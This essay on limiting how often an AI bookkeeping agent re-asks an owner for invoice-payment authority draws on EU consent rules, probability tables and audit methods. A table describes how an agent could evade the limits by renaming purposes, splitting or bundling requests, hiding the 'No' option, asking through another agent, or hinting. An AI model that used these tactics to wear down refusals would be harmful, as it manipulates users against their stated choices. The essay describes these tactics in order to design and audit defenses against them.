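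Article 5(2) almost certainly doesn't cover the bookkeeping agent, because the agent's maker is unlikely to be a gatekeeper and permission to pay invoices isn't consent to the use of personal data. The agent's designers can therefore use the rule only as a model.

### The proposed limit for cookie banners

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding Article 88a to the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law. *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact* (Schöttle and Calabro, 2025) explains that a website would have to let people refuse cookies with a single click or something equally easy. After a refusal, it couldn't ask again "for the same purpose" for at least six months. Schöttle and Calabro note that "the same purpose" is unclear when a service has several partly distinct functions.

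Schöttle and Calabro also point out that a website currently has to store a refusal of cookies in a cookie, so people who delete their cookies after every session see the banner again each time. The people most careful about their privacy may therefore have to refuse most often.

Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that on 21 October 2026 EU governments agreed on a negotiating position that would delete Article 88a from the proposal and cut the wait before asking again to four months. The limit would still apply to requests for the same purpose, as KOSMO's *Datenschutz oder Profit* reports, but it would be part of the ePrivacy Directive, an older law on electronic communications. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) had argued for keeping it there, while accepting that making refusals last longer is a legitimate aim. None of this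 is law yet. The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before negotiations can begin, and the proposal has drawn more than 1,000 amendments.

If the limit becomes law, it will apply when a chatbot asks to store or read information on a user's device for a purpose that needs consent, but not when it asks to spend the user's money.

### Objections from industry

Several European media associations called the Commission's version "disproportionate and unworkable", according to Agence Europe. Bertelsmann's *Digital Omnibus* argues that consent rates directly affect whether publishers can pay for journalism. That is a serious concern, and it shows that the companies asking have a lot to gain from a yes, but it doesn't show that people who refused would be glad to be asked again.

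Bertelsmann also argues that companies may need to ask again when they make material changes to a technology, a feature or a business model. This is convincing for people who have already agreed, because their old consent may not cover the changed service, but it is less convincing for people who refused. Companies decide when to change their products, so if every change allowed them to ask again, a company that released a new version each month could ask 12 times a year.

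ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, criticises the draft guidelines because it expects them to lead to more requests, since gatekeepers would have to ask separately about purposes such as personalising content, personalising advertisements and developing services. A limit on repeating each request doesn't limit how many different requests a person gets. ICLE imagines a user who has clicked through years of consent boxes and now lets a malicious app read her private messages after a quick glance at the permissions. The bookkeeping agent could cause the same problem if it asked for 20 minor permissions before an important one.

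ICLE also fears that neutral wording will prevent companies from warning users about real dangers. A limit on the agent should therefore apply to its requests but not to necessary warnings.

### What a waiting period can and can't do

A wait can let the pressure of a conversation fade. In Dolinski's experiment with students, people who had just refused a request were less likely to agree to another one after a delay of two or three days. A week is probably long enough for the pressure to fade. Longer waits mainly reduce the number of requests, and they do so less effectively than one might expect.

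Suppose an owner who opposes the authority has a 10% chance of agreeing each time the agent asks, and each answer is independent of the others. The agent asks on the first day and again after every wait, for five years.

| Wait after each refusal | Requests in five years | Chance that she has agreed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15 | 79% |
| 6 months | 10 | 65% |
| 12 months | 5 | 41% |
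| 12 months, with no third request | 2 | 19% |

These figures are too high if some people never give in. If half of all opponents always refuse and the rest agree to each request with probability 0.2, then 48% of opponents will have agreed after five years when the agent waits four months between requests, and 34% when it waits twelve. That is still a lot of unwanted agreement for an agent that asks at most three times a year.

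The waiting periods in the EU rules have the same weakness. They slow down an asker who keeps trying new framings but don't stop it, and the asker can prepare a new wording during each wait. For a permission as serious as control of a bank account, the agent also needs a limit on the total number of times it can ask.

### Count, new information, or the user's initiative

The simplest limit on the total number of requests is a fixed count, such as two. Anyone can check it, and the agent can't argue its way around it. But a fixed count also lets the agent ask a second time when nothing has changed, and designers may treat it as an allowance to use up. Limiting each tactic separately can still permit many attempts. The persuasive agent that Smith and colleagues built could use each of its 17 tactics three times, so that limit alone would have permitted 51 attempts.

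Another option is to let the agent ask again only when it has new information. This fits the distinction between a new reason and another description, and it would have ruled out the "trial". But a language model can nearly always find something new to mention. The firm gets about 600 invoices a year, so there will be a new late payment or a new total every few days. If the agent judges whether the facts it has found are important enough to justify asking again, it will tend to decide that they are.

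The strictest option is to let only the user reopen the matter. This protects refusals best and is easy to audit, since any second request from the agent breaks the rule. But it also stops the agent from asking people who would have been glad to hear from it again. In the invented group of 1,000 users, that could be up to 210 of those who refused the first request.

A combination works better than any of these alone. The agent should normally wait for the owner to reopen the subject, but it may ask once more if her reasons for refusing no longer apply. Her reasons are a better test than the agent's facts because she chose them and stated them before the agent had any need to get around them.

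In the invented group, this could recover up to 162 of the 180 people who still misunderstood after the first request, if they had named the mistake as their only reason. Few opponents would hear a second request, but some would, because people make polite excuses. An owner who doesn't trust the agent may say she would be "stuck with it until the end of the year" because it sounds kinder. That is one reason to stop for good after a second refusal.

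### A rule for the invoice agent

The designers could give the agent this rule:

"Ask the owner once. Treat any reply except a clear yes or a question as a refusal. Seven days of silence also counts as a refusal, as does a yes that she later withdraws. A refusal covers every arrangement in which you would pay an invoice before she has approved it, whatever its name, amount or length. After a refusal, you may correct one error, but do not repeat the request. Ask a second time only if none of the reasons she gave still applies and at least twelve months have passed since she refused. If she gave no reason, do not ask again. After a second refusal, wait until she raises the subject. Check the shared record before you ask, and if you cannot read it, do not ask."

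The rule counts closing a request as a refusal, which is stricter than the draft guidelines, where a closed request is treated as unanswered. An owner who never read the message loses something under this rule, but she can still say yes on the eighth day, and the agent can list the requested authority in her settings, where she can find it without being asked. If she replies "ask me in March", she has agreed to be asked again then.

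To decide whether a request is the same as an earlier one, the rule compares what the agent could do if the user agreed. By that test, the "trial" is the same request, and so is an authority that expires after a month. The EU rules compare purposes, but an agent can easily redescribe its purpose. It could say that it first wanted the authority to save time and now wants it to prevent late fees.

An authority limited to 500 euros is harder to classify, because it is a different offer and the owner might like it. But if smaller versions counted as new requests, the agent could propose 4,000 euros, then 3,000, and so on down to 500. The agent does better to include the alternatives in the first request, asking whether she wants it to pay all invoices up to 5,000 euros, only those under 500, or none. If she answers "none", she has refused the smaller version too.

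When a user refuses because of a mistake, the agent may correct one error without asking her for anything. It can explain more if she asks.

*How long to wait.* Twelve months is the only EU figure that is already law, but that doesn't make it right for invoices. If an owner refused only because of a mistake and doesn't come back after the correction, she could spend another 24 hours on approvals and pay another 1,200 euros in late fees before the agent may ask again. A designer could reasonably choose one month instead, because the limit of two requests protects the owner more than the length of the wait does. The wait does prevent the company from making a small change the week after she refuses and claiming it has met her objection.

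The agent may ask again only if new facts address every reason she gave for refusing. Suppose her bank starts to hold every payment for two days, during which she can see it and cancel it. That would largely answer her wish to see money before it leaves. But if she had also said that approvals take hardly any time, and they still take six minutes a day, that reason would remain and the agent couldn't ask again. It could still mention the new policy once, because she would want to know about it anyway, and let her draw her own conclusion. Another year of late fees, a new version of the agent, or more firms using the authority would not justify asking again.

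The company should attach the record of a refusal to the firm's account, not to a conversation or device, so that it applies across sessions and programs. Every program that works on the account has to read the record before asking. The agent should log each request before sending it, so that the record includes requests that were never answered. If the record is unavailable, the agent shouldn't ask. By contrast, the draft guidelines let a gatekeeper ask again when the marker is gone. A gatekeeper may have no way to recognise an anonymous visitor, but the bookkeeping company knows its customer. If she clears her chat history, the company should keep the refusal unless she deletes that too.

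Designers shouldn't rely on instructions alone to make the model follow these rules, because tests by Yue and colleagues showed that such instructions don't always make much difference. A safer design routes permission requests through a separate program that checks the record and counts the requests. The model could still put a request in an ordinary message, so someone also has to read a sample of those messages.

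### Ways around the rule

An agent under pressure to get agreement, or a company that profits from agreement, could follow the wording of a rule and still keep asking.

| Evasion | What the owner sees | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming the purpose | "Would you like to switch on Smart Approvals?" | The rule compares what the agent could do, not names |
| Splitting the request | "May I pay just the electricity bill automatically?" A week later, the agent asks about the rent. | A refusal covers smaller versions |
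| Bundling | "Approve today's three invoices and turn on automatic payment." | The authority needs a question and an answer of its own |
| Treating a no as a dismissal | Two buttons, "Yes" and "Later" | Anything except a yes or a question is a refusal |
| Asking through another agent | The firm's email assistant offers to "handle supplier messages from start to finish, including payment". | All programs read the same record |
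| Hinting | "Another 40 euros in late fees today. This was avoidable." | Reports keep the same form whether or not she has refused |

Bundling is effective because the owner can't refuse without giving up something she needs. If the only button for approving today's invoices also grants the authority, she can't withhold the authority without delaying payments to her suppliers. For much the same reason, the GDPR requires a request for consent in a written declaration to be clearly distinguishable from other matters. Under the draft guidelines, however, gatekeepers should combine requests that concern the same purpose, so that people face fewer prompts. An agent can follow both principles by asking one question about one permission, however many internal systems need the answer.

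The two-button design uses the exception for dismissals as a loophole. If the clock starts only when the user actively refuses, it never starts on a screen without a "No" button. An auditor can spot this quickly by looking at the screen, but a chat may have no buttons, so the agent, or the software that sorts its conversations, has to decide whether "let's leave it for now" was a no. The limit proposed here avoids that decision because it doesn't depend on an active refusal.

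Another agent is harder to deal with if it belongs to a different company. The owner may be happy to hear a competitor's offer, and her refusal of one agent is little evidence that she would refuse another. The original company shouldn't arrange for a partner to ask on its behalf, but it can't stop unrelated companies from asking. One remedy would be a signal that the user sets once and every agent has to respect. The Commission proposed something similar for websites in Article 88b, under which browsers would pass on a person's choice about cookies, but EU governments deleted that article too. Bertelsmann objects that whoever controls the browser would control the defaults and the wording of the question, and might have commercial interests of its own. The same would be true of a company whose assistant controlled all other agents' access to the user.

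Hints are the hardest to police because they can contain information the owner should have, such as late fees. A bookkeeping agent shouldn't hide those fees, but it can report them in a monthly summary that looks the same for owners who granted the authority and owners who refused it. If only the owners who refused get a message each time a fee is charged, the messages are effectively requests for that authority.

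No rule of this kind limits a search across users, so someone has to check the company's message tests separately.

### Checking the records

The company can check whether the rule is working by looking at what happened after each request. Suppose it had no limit on asking again, and its users were the invented group of 1,000. Within three months, 5% of the people who wanted the arrangement withdrew the authority, compared with 40% of the opponents who had agreed to it.

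| Request | Share of those asked who agree | Share of those who agreed and later withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 10% |
| 2 | 35% | 12% |
| 3 | 14% | 29% |
| 4 | 10% | 38% |

The agreement rate is hard to interpret on its own. Most of the willing users have already agreed by the second request, but the rate hardly changes because the agent has corrected a common misunderstanding. A company whose agent wore people down could see the same pattern. Withdrawals help distinguish these explanations because, after a real correction, people who agreed on the second request should be about as content as those who agreed on the first.

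The company has to count withdrawals separately for each request, because the overall rate, 14% in this example, might not worry anyone. It should also expect that some users who regret agreeing won't withdraw, because they forget that they granted an authority or feel bound by their earlier yes. A company can also lower its withdrawal rate just by making the setting hard to find, so a low rate is no evidence that users are content if withdrawing takes more steps than agreeing did.

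A second check is whether the agent explains again to users who misunderstood and agreed as often as to users who misunderstood and refused. The agent asks everyone a comprehension question, so the company can identify users who answered wrongly. If 100 of them refused and 100 agreed, and the agent explained again to 90 of those who refused but only 20 of those who agreed, it is using explanation to get agreement. The comparison has to be limited to users who answered wrongly, because those who refuse may misunderstand more often, and raw totals would then make a fair agent look biased.

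The records may be wrong. If the software has labelled half of all refusals "no response", the counts for each request will look better than they should, so an auditor should read a sample of the conversations with that label. The auditor should also search for every permission, whatever its name, that would let any program pay an invoice before the owner approves it.

Test accounts avoid some of these problems. An auditor can set up an invented firm in a copy of the system, refuse to grant the authority in several ways ("no", "not for me", "maybe later", silence), and move the clock forward by two years. If the firm never gives a reason, it should receive exactly one request in total from all of the company's programs. Any further request breaks the rule, and the auditor doesn't have to judge whether its wording was manipulative.
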